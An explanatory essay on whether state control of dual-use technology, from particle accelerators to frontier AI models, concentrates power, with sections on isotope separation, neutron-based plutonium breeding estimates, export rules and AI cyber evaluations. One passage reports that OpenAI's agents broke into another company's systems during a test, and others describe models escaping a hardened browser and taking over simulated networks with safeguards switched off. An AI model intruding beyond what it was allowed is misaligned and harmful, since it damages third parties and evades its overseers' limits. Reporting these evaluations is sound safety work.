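# Particle accelerators, advanced AI and state monopoly: does government control of dual-use technology concentrate power?

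## The argument and its terms

A dual-use technology is one whose civilian form also gives a substantial military or coercive capability. Particle accelerators and the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models are two examples. Both grew out of research and have large civilian uses, and governments have taken an interest in both for security reasons. During the Second World War the United States enriched uranium for an atomic bomb in calutrons, which physicists developed from an early accelerator to separate uranium isotopes with a magnet. In June 2026 the US government ordered the AI developer Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

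Governments usually defend such restrictions as a way to keep a dangerous capability from people who would misuse it. Critics worry that a government with the authority to decide who may use a powerful technology may end up as the only party that uses it without limits, which could itself be a source of power.

### Accelerators and frontier models

A particle accelerator is a machine that uses electric and magnetic fields to drive charged particles, such as electrons or protons, to high energy. The well-known giant research machines are a small minority. Sheehy (2024), in *Applications of Particle Accelerators*, puts the number of accelerators worldwide at over 50,000, more than half of them in industry and most of the rest in medicine. About 12,500 are hospital machines for treating cancer. In these machines, a structure usually between 30 centimetres and a metre long accelerates a beam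 of electrons, and a magnet guides the beam onto a metal target, which gives off X-rays. The machine rotates around the patient so that beams from many angles meet in the tumour, which reduces damage to the healthy tissue around it.

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It is stored as a file of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run it on suitable hardware. Training and running it take compute, meaning specialised chips and time on them. Most frontier developers keep their weights private and sell access. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Civilian uses of frontier models include finding and fixing software flaws, which Anthropic describes as daily work for the people who defend computer systems.

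The frontier of AI shifts, and rule-makers define it differently. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by capability and sets no fixed threshold for size or training compute. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) likewise treats frontier models as the subset of general-purpose models at or near the state of the art. California's law, as the California Department of Technology describes it, instead counts a model as frontier once its training, including any later rounds, has used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A restriction based on relative capability covers a handful of leading models and stops applying to each as better ones appear, whereas one based on a fixed number covers more and more models as compute gets cheaper.

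### What counts as dual use

Under European Union law, as summarised on EUR-Lex, the Union's legal database, dual-use items are those, including software and technology, that can serve both civil and military purposes. *Definition of dual-use items*, on Luxembourg's government portal Guichet.lu, gives as examples a computer of a certain capacity that could be used to make missiles and a naturally occurring virus such as Ebola. CFG's *Double-edged tech*, a 2024 think-tank brief, takes its definition from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement that 42 countries recognise, but notes that a US regulation on pathogen research uses "dual-use" more broadly, to include work that might affect public health, crops or the environment.

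The argument about power depends on a narrow sense of "dual use", in which the civilian form itself gives a *substantial* military or coercive capability. Taken literally, "can serve both purposes" would cover lorries and tinned food. The narrow sense excludes two things that people often confuse with dual use.

A pure weapon, such as a nuclear warhead, has no medical or educational use, so a government can forbid private ownership of it without taking anything from a hospital or a university. Every restriction on a dual-use technology hinders some civilian work, and somebody has to decide, case by case, who may continue.

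The other kind of dual-use technology is general-purpose and has only incidental military value. Armies use diesel engines, but owning one doesn't give anyone the power to coerce a country. The phrase "general-purpose AI" can mislead here, since it refers to the range of tasks a model performs, and a model may do all of them badly. Whether a general-purpose model is dual-use in the narrow sense depends on what it can do.

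Scale can determine whether a technology counts as dual-use. Several American universities have announced that they hold between 100 and 300 of Nvidia's H100 chips for academic research, and CFG considers that treating every chip as a dual-use technology may be an overreaction. The accumulation of such chips in very large clusters, and how they are used, might justify concern. AI is also hard to classify under the older export rules. As CFG points out, both the Wassenaar Arrangement and the EU regulation cover software for developing weapons but exempt software that is "generally available to the public", and a chatbot with millions of users might be either covered or exempt.

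### Four kinds of control

Discussions of government control often conflate four conditions that can occur separately. To distinguish them, suppose that ten laboratories in one country each own the same type of machine, which produces medical isotopes at low power and could produce material for weapons at full power. A ministry licenses every use.

Gatekeeping means that a government decides who may use a technology that others own and operate. If the ministry licenses all ten laboratories to run at full power, the country has only gatekeeping, because every laboratory has full use of the technology even though the ministry could refuse it.

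Now the ministry limits the laboratories to low power and allows only its own defence institute to book the machines at full power. This is a state monopoly, in which a government is the only party able or allowed to use a technology at full capability. The laboratories still make isotopes and publish papers, and no machine has changed owner, so ownership is a poor test for a state monopoly.

A state has a strategic monopoly when it holds a decisive capability that no other state can match or deter. If a neighbouring country has ten such machines of its own, the ministry has a monopoly at home but not a strategic one. There is also no strategic monopoly if the neighbour has no machines but can deter the state by credibly threatening to destroy the ten laboratories. A state can also have a strategic monopoly without a domestic one. If only one country had the machine, all ten of its laboratories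 could run at full power without a licence, and the state could still draw on a strategic monopoly in wartime.

Concentration of power means that fewer people can impose decisions on others, and fewer can stop them. It is a matter of degree. Suppose the defence institute has to publish each full-power run, a court can halt the runs, and parliament can dismiss the minister. If the minister instead booked the machines in secret and answered to nobody, the state monopoly would be the same, but power would be far more concentrated. Even gatekeeping alone can concentrate power a little. A ministry that can refuse licences without giving reasons has power over ten laboratory directors, who may hesitate to criticise it even if it has never refused a licence.

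The far end of this scale is a future in which a small number of people make all of the important decisions. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice on global problems, discusses this future in *Extreme power concentration*. The definition used here also covers much milder degrees of concentration.

A state monopoly on a technology also differs from the state's monopoly on force, the older principle that only the state may lawfully use or authorise violence. A state can forbid private violence while companies own and operate technology of great military value. An essay in Asia Times on the US Department of War's dispute with Anthropic sets the monopoly on force against the view that coercing the company extends government power into the private sphere and erodes democracy.

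### The argument in four premises

With these terms in hand, the argument that restriction concentrates power runs as follows.

Premise 1: The technology gives a decisive capability to whoever uses it fully.

Premise 2: Its dual-use character gives governments a reason and a means to restrict it.

Premise 3: Restriction tends to leave the government as the only unrestricted user.

Premise 4: Sole unrestricted use turns into power that existing checks do not contain.

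Conclusion: Government restriction of such a technology tends to concentrate power in the government that restricts it.

In premise 1, "decisive" means capable of settling a conflict, whether a war or a struggle for control of a country. A technology that only makes an army or a police force somewhat better does not qualify. For AI, 80,000 Hours imagines a small group that commands a vast workforce of AI systems and so no longer needs large numbers of people to go along with its plans. In the same article, it acknowledges that AI capabilities may never become that powerful, in which case premise 1 would be false for AI and the remaining premises would hardly apply to it.

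Premise 2 covers both the reason for government control and the means. Military use gives a government the reason. The means is whatever it can physically or legally get hold of, such as a large machine at a known address, a shipment of chips or a company with a head office. CFG observes that AI models and algorithms are easy to share and hard to control, while compute is physical and therefore easier to trace. Civilian use also gives a government grounds to license the technology instead of banning it, and licensing creates a permanent office with the power to refuse permission.

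Premise 3 is a claim about how institutions tend to behave, so history could support or undermine it. In principle, a ministry could submit its own institute to the same rules as everyone else, or give trusted outsiders full access. The research organisation Forethought makes a related claim in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on whether Western countries should merge their efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people can. Forethought expects that the fewer projects there are, the more closely each will be tied to the US government, partly because a government has limited attention. But a merger is a much stronger step than a licence, so the note supports premise 3 only to the extent that gatekeeping leads towards a merger or has similar effects.

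"Existing checks" in premise 4 means courts, elections, the press, rival firms, and a ruler's need for many people to carry out orders. Forethought gives a reason to doubt that formal checks would hold. Firms are constrained by competition because they must compete to survive, but the rules on a single official project are policies that those in charge can reverse. Forethought also accepts in the same note that a single project with well-designed checks and a market for its services might concentrate power only slightly. Someone who thinks the checks would hold can therefore accept the first three premises and still reject the conclusion. In many democracies, parliaments and courts have kept control of an army that no private party can match, so premise 4 requires the new technology to differ in some way that defeats these checks.

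The premises do not mention strategic monopoly. A foreign rival with the same technology may restrain what a government does abroad without protecting the people that government rules. The argument can therefore hold for a country that dominates no one outside its borders.

### Misuse and abuse of control

The rival argument also begins from premise 1. If full use of a technology gives anyone a decisive capability, then each additional unrestricted user is one more person who could cause a catastrophe, through malice or on someone else's orders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats malicious use as a class of risks that includes cyberattacks and biological and chemical risks. Even 80,000 Hours, which is concerned about concentrated power, grants that the risk of catastrophic misuse would be much lower if only one actor had access to dangerous capabilities. Waiting for a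 disaster before acting may also be too late, because a developer cannot take back a model's weights after releasing them. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats this irreversibility as a defining feature of such releases. On this view, governments should practise nonproliferation, which means keeping a dangerous capability from spreading to more holders, and should accept some concentration of power to prevent mass death.

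The dispute therefore depends on how two dangers compare, misuse and abuse of control. Misuse is deliberate harm that someone does with a technology they can access. Abuse of control is harm that the people who decide on access do with that control. In the country with ten laboratories, a researcher who secretly makes weapon material commits misuse. A minister abuses control if he withholds licences from laboratories that employ his critics, or if he shuts everyone else out of the full-power machines and then uses them against his opponents.

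The risk of catastrophic misuse grows with the number of users. Suppose that each unrestricted user has a chance *p* of causing a catastrophe in any given year, independently of the others. With *n* users, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is, for illustration, one in a thousand, that chance is 0.1% for one user, about 1% for ten and about 63% for a thousand. A licensing office reduces *n* and tries to turn away the applicants with the highest *p*.

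Abuse of control depends on who holds the office, what the technology lets them do, and who could still stop them, so it does not follow this formula. Cutting the number of users from a thousand to one removes nearly all of the misuse in the sum above, but it also removes 999 parties who might have matched the remaining user or exposed what that user was doing. Which effect is larger depends on quantities nobody has measured well, including how often people with a catastrophic capability would use it and how often officials with unchecked control would abuse it.

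The two harms may also differ in kind, since a pandemic kills people, while a permanent dictatorship may leave most of them alive but without any say in how they live. Both sides argue that the harm they fear would be irreversible. Advocates of restriction point to model weights that nobody can recall, and 80,000 Hours warns that people who gain concentrated power will use it to entrench themselves. Even on the narrower question of a single Western project, Forethought calls the overall balance very unclear, and leans tentatively against such a project because it would concentrate power.

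Company executives, like governments, could abuse their control over AI. A company that keeps its weights private decides who may use its best model and on what terms. A measure meant to restrain one group can also strengthen another. 80,000 Hours gives the example of closer government oversight of AI companies, which might make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for government officials to do so.

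## What makes a particle accelerator dual-use

Physicists built the first particle accelerators to study the atom. Ernest Rutherford had to rely on the weak particles that natural radioactive sources give off, so in 1927 he asked an audience at the Royal Society to develop machines that could produce stronger ones. *Considerations for Export Control of Accelerators and Accelerator Components* (Roddy, 2024), a report that Oak Ridge National Laboratory prepared for the US government, describes his request. Less than twenty years after the speech, the United States was using calutrons to enrich uranium for an atomic bomb.

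The military value of an accelerator depends on how its fast-moving particles are used. A magnet can sort them by mass, which separates isotopes. The particles can knock neutrons out of other atoms, and those neutrons can turn uranium or thorium into fissile material. They can produce X-rays that show the inside of a dense object. In theory they could destroy a missile, although no country has fielded such a weapon.

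### Sorting uranium with a magnet

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different masses. Only about 0.7% of it is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a bomb's chain reaction, and almost all the rest is uranium-238. The two behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so separating them usually takes a physical process that responds to the small difference in mass.

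A calutron separates uranium isotopes by giving uranium atoms an electric charge, accelerating them into a beam and bending the beam with a magnetic field. Heavier atoms follow a wider curve than lighter ones, so uranium-238 and uranium-235 arrive in slightly different places, where separate containers can collect them. For atoms with the same charge that have passed through the same voltage, the radius of the curve is proportional to the square root of the mass. The square root of 238/235 is about 1.006, so the two radii differ by only about 0.6%.

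A beam carries very little uranium at any moment, so enriching enough for a bomb takes many machines and a great deal of electricity. The United States used this method at Oak Ridge during the Second World War, and Iraq later tried to copy it. Accelerator mass spectrometry applies the same principle on a tiny scale, sorting the atoms of a small sample by mass to count rare isotopes. *Overview of Accelerator Applications for Security and Defense* (Antolak, 2015) includes contributions to isotope separation among the national-security uses of accelerators.

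### Making fissile material with neutrons

Uranium-238 cannot sustain a bomb's chain reaction, but when its nucleus absorbs a neutron, two radioactive decays turn it into plutonium-239, which can. A similar process turns thorium-232 into uranium-233, which is also fissile. Both conversions require enormous numbers of neutrons. Reactors supply them because their chain reactions release neutrons continuously, and Roddy notes that every state with nuclear weapons has obtained its plutonium from reactors.

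An accelerator can also supply neutrons, by driving particles into heavy atoms. Kemp (2005), in *Nuclear Proliferation with Particle Accelerators*, traces the idea to 1941, when the chemist Glenn Seaborg and his group used an accelerator to make the first plutonium-239, in microgram quantities. Methods at the time produced at most one neutron per accelerated particle, too few for bulk production. In 1948 researchers found that much more energetic particles released about twelve neutrons each, which made large-scale production conceivable.

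The United States soon began work on a production accelerator at Livermore in California, but cancelled it after prospectors found rich uranium deposits in the country. Canada had plans for such a machine from 1951 and was still pursuing the concept in 1981. Russia studied similar systems in the 1960s and 1970s, and several American laboratories ran a joint programme from 1975 to 1988.

Governments that returned to the idea still preferred reactors. In the 1990s the US Department of Energy needed a new source of tritium, a form of hydrogen that increases the power of nuclear weapons, and narrowed the choice to a reactor or an accelerator. In December 1998 the Secretary of Energy chose a commercial reactor as the main source and kept the accelerator as a backup. Critics of the accelerator objected mainly to its cost, according to Roddy. Few countries had more experience with large accelerators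 than the United States, so its decision is good evidence that a government with a free choice will build or use a reactor, but weaker evidence about a government that has to hide its work.

### Maintaining weapons, and beams as weapons

Accelerators also help nuclear-armed states maintain their weapons. These states need to know whether ageing weapons are still safe and would still work. They rely partly on computer simulations, whose accuracy depends on measurements. Antolak, who worked at Sandia National Laboratories, describes accelerator experiments that fill gaps in the data on how radiation interacts with materials. Some accelerators also produce very short, intense flashes of X-rays, which let researchers photograph fast-moving objects.

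This work makes existing arsenals more dependable, but none of it gives a bomb to a country that lacks one. It already takes place largely inside government laboratories, because fissile material brings health, safety and licensing problems that make other sites less suitable. In this field, a government can come close to being the only user by keeping the material to itself, without restricting anyone else's accelerator.

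Beam weapons were a more ambitious project. During the "Star Wars" missile-defence effort of the 1980s, researchers tried to intercept missiles with particle beams that would overheat them or damage their structure. Charged particles repel one another, so a beam of them spreads out quickly over a long distance. Designers therefore favoured beams of neutral atoms, which an accelerator can produce only indirectly, by accelerating charged particles that then pick up electrons and lose their charge.

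The research remained useful in other areas. It contributed to the radio-frequency quadrupole, a compact accelerator component. Researchers had also tested induction accelerators, which can handle very strong beams, for firing particles through the atmosphere, and they later used the same type of machine to produce X-ray flashes. In 2015, Antolak expected that newer designs, then still in development, would make beam technology usable in the field.

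A more common security use is inspection, where accelerators produce the X-rays that scan lorries and shipping containers at ports. They can also replace strong radioactive sources in hospitals and factories, which security officials worry about because a terrorist could spread the contents with a conventional explosive. Accelerators and X-ray machines now deliver most external radiotherapy in the United States and Europe, but elsewhere Antolak counted more than 10,000 treatment units that still used radioactive cobalt. A broad restriction on exporting accelerators, intended to reduce the risk from nuclear material, could keep those units in service longer and so increase the risk from radioactive sources.

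### How many neutrons a bomb takes

Making fissile material is the route that comes closest to dual use in the narrow sense. Whether a particular accelerator qualifies depends on how many neutrons it can produce.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear facilities, defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of fissile material that a first-generation weapon needs. For plutonium-239 it is 8 kilograms. Ball, Peterson and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Proliferation via Fissile Material Breeding*, put this at about 2 × 10²⁵ nuclei. Each new nucleus of plutonium uses up one neutron, so the shortest possible production time is

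*t* = *N* / *S*

where *N* is the number of nuclei and *S* is the number of neutrons that the machine produces each second.

Neutron generators are small accelerators that laboratories and companies buy as a source of neutrons. According to Ball and colleagues, they produce between 10⁷ and 10¹¹ neutrons a second. At the top of that range, *t* is 2 × 10¹⁴ seconds, or a little over six million years. At the bottom, it is about 63 billion years. Roddy shows a somewhat stronger compact device that produces 5 × 10¹¹ neutrons a second, for which *t* is about 1.3 million years.

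Some critics of the IAEA's figure think a weapon needs only a half or a third of that amount. Even if they are right, the best generator in Ball and colleagues' range would need at least two million years.

The formula also overstates how quickly an accelerator could produce material, since it assumes that no neutron is wasted. For comparison, Ball and colleagues, including Kemp, studied a planned type of fusion power plant that would produce around 10²⁰ neutrons a second. Dividing *N* by that number gives a little over two days. In their simulations of the whole plant, a significant quantity took up to six months, depending partly on how much uranium or thorium the operator added, because most of the neutrons in such a plant are used for other purposes or lost.

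Roddy collects estimates for very powerful accelerators from three published design studies that followed the Livermore work. In these designs, an accelerator would feed neutrons into a large mass of uranium and produce an estimated 675 to 1,700 kilograms of plutonium a year, or about 80 to 210 significant quantities. The best ordinary generator would produce roughly a billionth as much, even with no losses. A machine a hundred times weaker than these designs would still produce about one or two significant quantities a year.

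These figures are for plants that nobody has built. The studies generally found the process promising and in need of more experiments, and did not recommend going further. Roddy concludes that very few existing accelerators are powerful enough to be a realistic proliferation threat, and that money and space are the main obstacles to building more. The Spallation Neutron Source at Oak Ridge, a research machine that makes intense beams of neutrons, cost $1.4 billion and occupies nearly 80 acres.

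However, an accelerator's fame and size are poor indicators of its danger. The Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, cost even more, at $4.7 billion. It gives each particle extraordinary energy, but someone producing plutonium would care about the total number of neutrons. The controls Roddy recommends apply only between a lower and an upper energy limit, and the collider's main ring is far above the upper one.

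The dual-use label fits very few of the world's accelerators. Cancer treatment and plutonium production can both use accelerators, but a hospital cannot turn its machine into a plutonium plant by changing the settings. The first premise of the argument about power is that full use of a technology gives a decisive capability. Among accelerators, this applies at most to a small class of very powerful machines, and their owner would still have to extract the plutonium and build a bomb.

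### Kemp's comparison with a small reactor

Kemp asked whether an accelerator could appeal to a country with modest technical skills that wanted only one or two bombs. He noted that such a country could accept methods that established nuclear powers had rejected as inefficient. To meet his standard, a programme had to produce enough fissile material for one bomb within two years, be secret or at least home-grown, and serve no civilian purpose. He compared accelerators with a small reactor on production rate, technical difficulty, means of acquisition, cost and ease of detection.

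Kemp took his example of a reactor from a 1977 report by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress. The reactor would produce about 7 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium a year. The Office thought that eight engineers and other specialists could oversee its construction in two to four years, and Kemp put the capital cost at $13.3 million in 2003 prices, excluding pay for the designers and operators. An accelerator would be hard to build on those terms. The Spallation Neutron Source cost about a hundred times as much. The comparison is rough, because scientists designed that machine for research of the highest quality and a weapons programme could use a far less capable one.

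Established nuclear powers had preferred reactors for their cost and reliability, and accelerator methods were considered hopelessly uneconomic. Kemp accepted that producing fissile material with an accelerator was still a technical challenge. But he argued that the experience of rich, established nuclear states does not show which method is better for a beginner, who faces export controls, shortages of skilled people and a need for secrecy.

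Kemp worried that a country might choose an accelerator even if a reactor was cheaper, easier to build and more productive, because accelerators were less closely supervised. Reactors had been at the centre of nonproliferation policy for decades, and exporters controlled the special materials that simple reactors need. But the IAEA was not required to inspect accelerators, and no multilateral export agreement specifically prevented countries from transferring accelerator technology. A government could therefore develop an accelerator slowly, and even with foreign help, without arousing suspicion.

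He also thought the technical obstacles were shrinking. Since the mid-1990s, research groups had published many designs for destroying nuclear waste with accelerators, and a would-be producer could learn from those designs. Manufacturers had also developed cheaper machines with strong beams for cancer treatment.

Twenty-one years later, Kemp's argument about incentives still seems sound, but there is little sign that any government has acted on it. Roddy calls accelerator systems commercially unviable and wasteful of energy, but grants that they might attract a country that wanted to make plutonium covertly. No such case is known, perhaps because countries found accelerators too difficult, or because one has kept its work secret. The first explanation is more likely for anything on the scale of the Spallation Neutron Source, because a facility that large would be hard to hide or explain.

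### What governments control

Kemp was writing about international agreements, but the United States already had its own rule. Under the Atomic Energy Act, Americans who help to produce fissile material abroad need the Secretary of Energy's permission. The detailed regulation is Part 810 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR Part 810). The Department of Energy's *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* (1999), a proposal to amend that regulation, cited studies in which some accelerator-driven systems could produce significant quantities of plutonium or uranium-233. The department wanted to state explicitly that its authority covered them.

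The final version, the Department of Energy's *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* (2000), bases control on purpose. An American needs permission to help with an accelerator system abroad if its purpose is to produce fissile material, or if the American "knows or has reason to know" that someone will use it that way. The rule excludes systems below a certain power, as it does small research reactors. It also excludes accelerators that could make fissile material but serve basic science, because the department did not want to control a machine for its capability alone.

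One person, an official at a technology firm, commented on the proposal and asked for a numerical limit on the strength of an accelerator's beam. The Department of Energy had considered such a limit at length and saw technical merit in it, but refused because it would have covered every sufficiently powerful machine, including those for harmless research, medicine and industry, and would have obstructed international cooperation.

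A rule based on purpose spares hospitals and physicists much paperwork, but it depends on knowing what a foreign customer intends. Kemp's hypothetical government, which seeks foreign help under a scientific pretext, would try to hide its purpose from suppliers. Judging purpose also gives officials more discretion than checking a number on a data sheet.

Waste-burning projects are a difficult case because their purpose is to destroy dangerous material, but the work might also involve processing fissile material, as the Department of Energy noted in 1999. These projects would join an accelerator to a subcritical reactor, whose chain reaction dies out without a steady supply of neutrons from outside. Roddy lists MYRRHA, a planned Belgian research reactor of this type, among the proposed machines.

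A revision by the Department of Energy (2015) kept the test of purpose. It covers the development, production and use of accelerator systems specially designed, used or intended for making plutonium or uranium-233. Its definition of enrichment includes any method of separation, so it also covers calutrons. It exempts publicly available information and the results of fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share.

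The regulation also applies inside the United States. If an employer gives controlled technology to a foreign national, the Department of Energy treats this as an export to that person's country, unless the employee is a permanent resident or has certain kinds of protected status. Companies told the department that the rules made skilled jobs harder to fill and that slow licensing decisions helped their foreign competitors. The department acknowledged the delays and promised a faster process, but would not relax the standard for approval.

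The rules remain in force. In May 2025, a copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces trade rules, still contained the clause on accelerator systems. In June 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration's *U.S. Department of Energy streamlines American civil nuclear exports to Thailand* (2026) announced that American companies could send certain nuclear technology to 51 destinations without advance approval, though they must still report what they send. This general permission has limits. According to Roddy, the regulation requires specific authorisation from the Secretary of Energy for help with a foreign production accelerator.

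Roddy's report, which the same agency commissioned, suggests going further. It says that new export controls on some accelerators and their key components "may be warranted", and it proposes numerical limits of the kind that the department rejected in 2000. The proposal may be older than its 2024 publication date suggests, because the text is a redacted version of an earlier document and the sources in its summary date from 2012 or before. The limits would fill part of the gap that Kemp identified, since a supplier would need a licence for a powerful machine even if the customer's stated purpose was innocent. They would also revive the department's objection that such limits burden harmless research.

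Part 810 is a form of gatekeeping over foreign assistance. The agency that administers it also maintains the American nuclear stockpile, so it has a military interest of its own. But the regulation does not decide who may run an accelerator inside the United States, where universities, hospitals and manufacturers run their machines at full power. Accelerators as a class therefore count against the third premise, that restriction tends to leave the government as the sole unrestricted user. They are a weak test of it, because most of them have no dangerous capability that a government would want to reserve for itself.

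### Accelerators and AI chips

Accelerators also help make the hardware that AI runs on. A computer chip works because its silicon contains carefully placed traces of other elements, such as boron or phosphorus, which change how it conducts electricity. Chip-makers place many of these atoms with ion implanters, small accelerators that fire charged atoms into the silicon. Sheehy explains that an implanter often contains a magnet that selects the right kind of atom from the beam. The calutron used the same principle to sort atoms.

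About 12,000 ion implanters are in operation, nearly as many as there are radiotherapy machines. Sheehy counts ion implantation among the technologies behind the growth in computing power over recent decades. It gives chip-makers more control than older methods, such as letting the added atoms diffuse into the silicon.

An implanter performs only one step in a long manufacturing process, so owning one does not by itself provide a weapon or an AI model. Chips for telephones, cars and televisions require the same step, so a government that restricted implanters to slow down AI would also harm most of the electronics industry. It could target AI more narrowly by controlling the finished AI chips, or access to the models that run on them.

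## What makes advanced AI dual-use, and how it differs from an accelerator

A government has little reason to restrict AI chips or models unless the models can do something dangerous. The evidence that they can is strongest for breaking into computer networks, ambiguous for biological weapons, and mostly indirect for the everyday work of a state, such as analysing intelligence. Some of the most important findings come from the companies that build the models, which set their own danger thresholds and run many of the tests.

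### Breaking into computer networks

To repair a security flaw, someone first has to find it, and whoever finds it could use it for an attack instead. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that during one evaluation, the company's model GPT-6 Astra discovered and used two zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. OpenAI began reporting them to the software's maintainers. An intelligence service that found the same flaws might have kept them secret and used them.

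The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation, tests models from outside the companies, often before their release. It builds cyber ranges, simulated networks for a model to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a 32-step attack on a company, from first exploring the network to taking it over, which AISI estimates would take humans about 20 hours. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

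A newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to AISI's May report, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The Decoder, a technology news site, had reported 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5 in an earlier round. Ten attempts is a small sample, so part of the rise from three successes to six may be luck. But the newer Mythos Preview also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before.

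Both ranges were easy targets because the models started with access to the network, no defenders responded, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI therefore built a harder range called Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Its protections include signed or encrypted internal traffic and a dedicated workstation for administrators (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The builders planted no route for an attacker to find. Each model was told to gain administrative control of the research systems and had to work out how.

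GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed the Zero Energy cybersecurity simulation every time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 out of 11 and 12 out of 12, respectively. A median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had spent five months on the simulation and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

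Several features of the test helped the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from assisting attacks. No security team was watching, and one of Windows' built-in protections was off for technical reasons. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the company's outward-facing computers. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber-defence agency, who warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. The article adds that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

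AISI nevertheless describes its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Haigh and AISI can both be right, because a larger budget or a human partner could get more out of the models, while a competent security team could stop some of the attacks that succeeded in the test.

### OpenAI's "Critical" designation

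OpenAI had made its own assessment of Astra three months earlier under its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy on dangerous capabilities. A model reaches the framework's "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for Astra. On 1 September, Astra became the first model that OpenAI placed at that level.

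Its evidence included Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. Astra might have seen those vulnerabilities during training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer ones. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led assessments, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

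OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran these tests and judged the results. A developer has reason to play down a danger that would delay a release, but also to advertise how powerful its product is. The designation had drawbacks for OpenAI, which limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber functions. The company had already delayed parts of the model's development, partly because its own agents had broken into another company's systems during a test. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that the new safeguards could interrupt legitimate work. The Zero Energy results give OpenAI's verdict some outside support, because AISI's test closely resembles the second condition.

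Progress has also been fast. AISI tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and the next two models it reported on, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded that trend. The measure is now close to its limit because only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

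A capability can be dangerous without being decisive. The Jakarta Post mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Engadget describes one that disabled some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions for days. Such attacks are serious, but they leave a government in power. The NCSC, in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), expects AI to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile groups without fundamentally changing their goals. In cybersecurity, frontier models already meet the narrow definition of dual use, but the evidence that they give anyone a decisive capability is much weaker.

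### Biological weapons

A biological weapon could kill far more people than an attack on a computer network, but how much AI would help someone make one is harder to measure, because a model's written answers don't show whether a person could carry out the laboratory work. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks, some with help from AI models and the others with only ordinary internet sources. Of those with AI help, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

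The trial provides no evidence that AI turned beginners into competent laboratory biologists, but it cannot exclude a moderate effect. The percentages amount to about four people in one group and five in the other. With so few successes, the results are compatible, by a rough calculation, with AI raising the completion rate by about six percentage points, which would nearly double it. The participants also used models from mid-2025, which are well behind those of late 2026. Because the participants were novices, the trial provides little evidence about people who already have training.

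In June 2026 Anthropic published findings about those more capable users in its system card, a document about a model's testing and risks, for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups that wanted to do harm. This is compatible with the trial, since a group with trained staff and a laboratory can act on advice that a beginner would not know how to use. However, Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the company's own threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI had also applied its own threshold in its cyber designation.

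Some biological capability belongs to specialised models instead of chatbots. In October 2026 AISI reported on a safeguard for open-weight protein models that removes dangerous material from their training data. AISI found the method effective and selective, but warned that further training might undo it. If that result holds up, developers can sometimes leave dangerous capabilities out of a biological model and keep much of what makes it useful. It is hard to see how the same method would work in cybersecurity, where defenders need the same skills as attackers.

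### Work that a state needs people to do

A state can do little without analysts, officials and soldiers. Suppose an intelligence agency intercepts a million messages a day and one analyst can read 500. Reading them all would take 2,000 analysts, whom the agency would have to recruit, vet, train and pay, so in practice it reads only a fraction. If an AI model could do the reading, the main limit would be the number of chips. The agency could double its capacity by renting twice as many chips, and could use the same model on tax records or military supply plans the next day.

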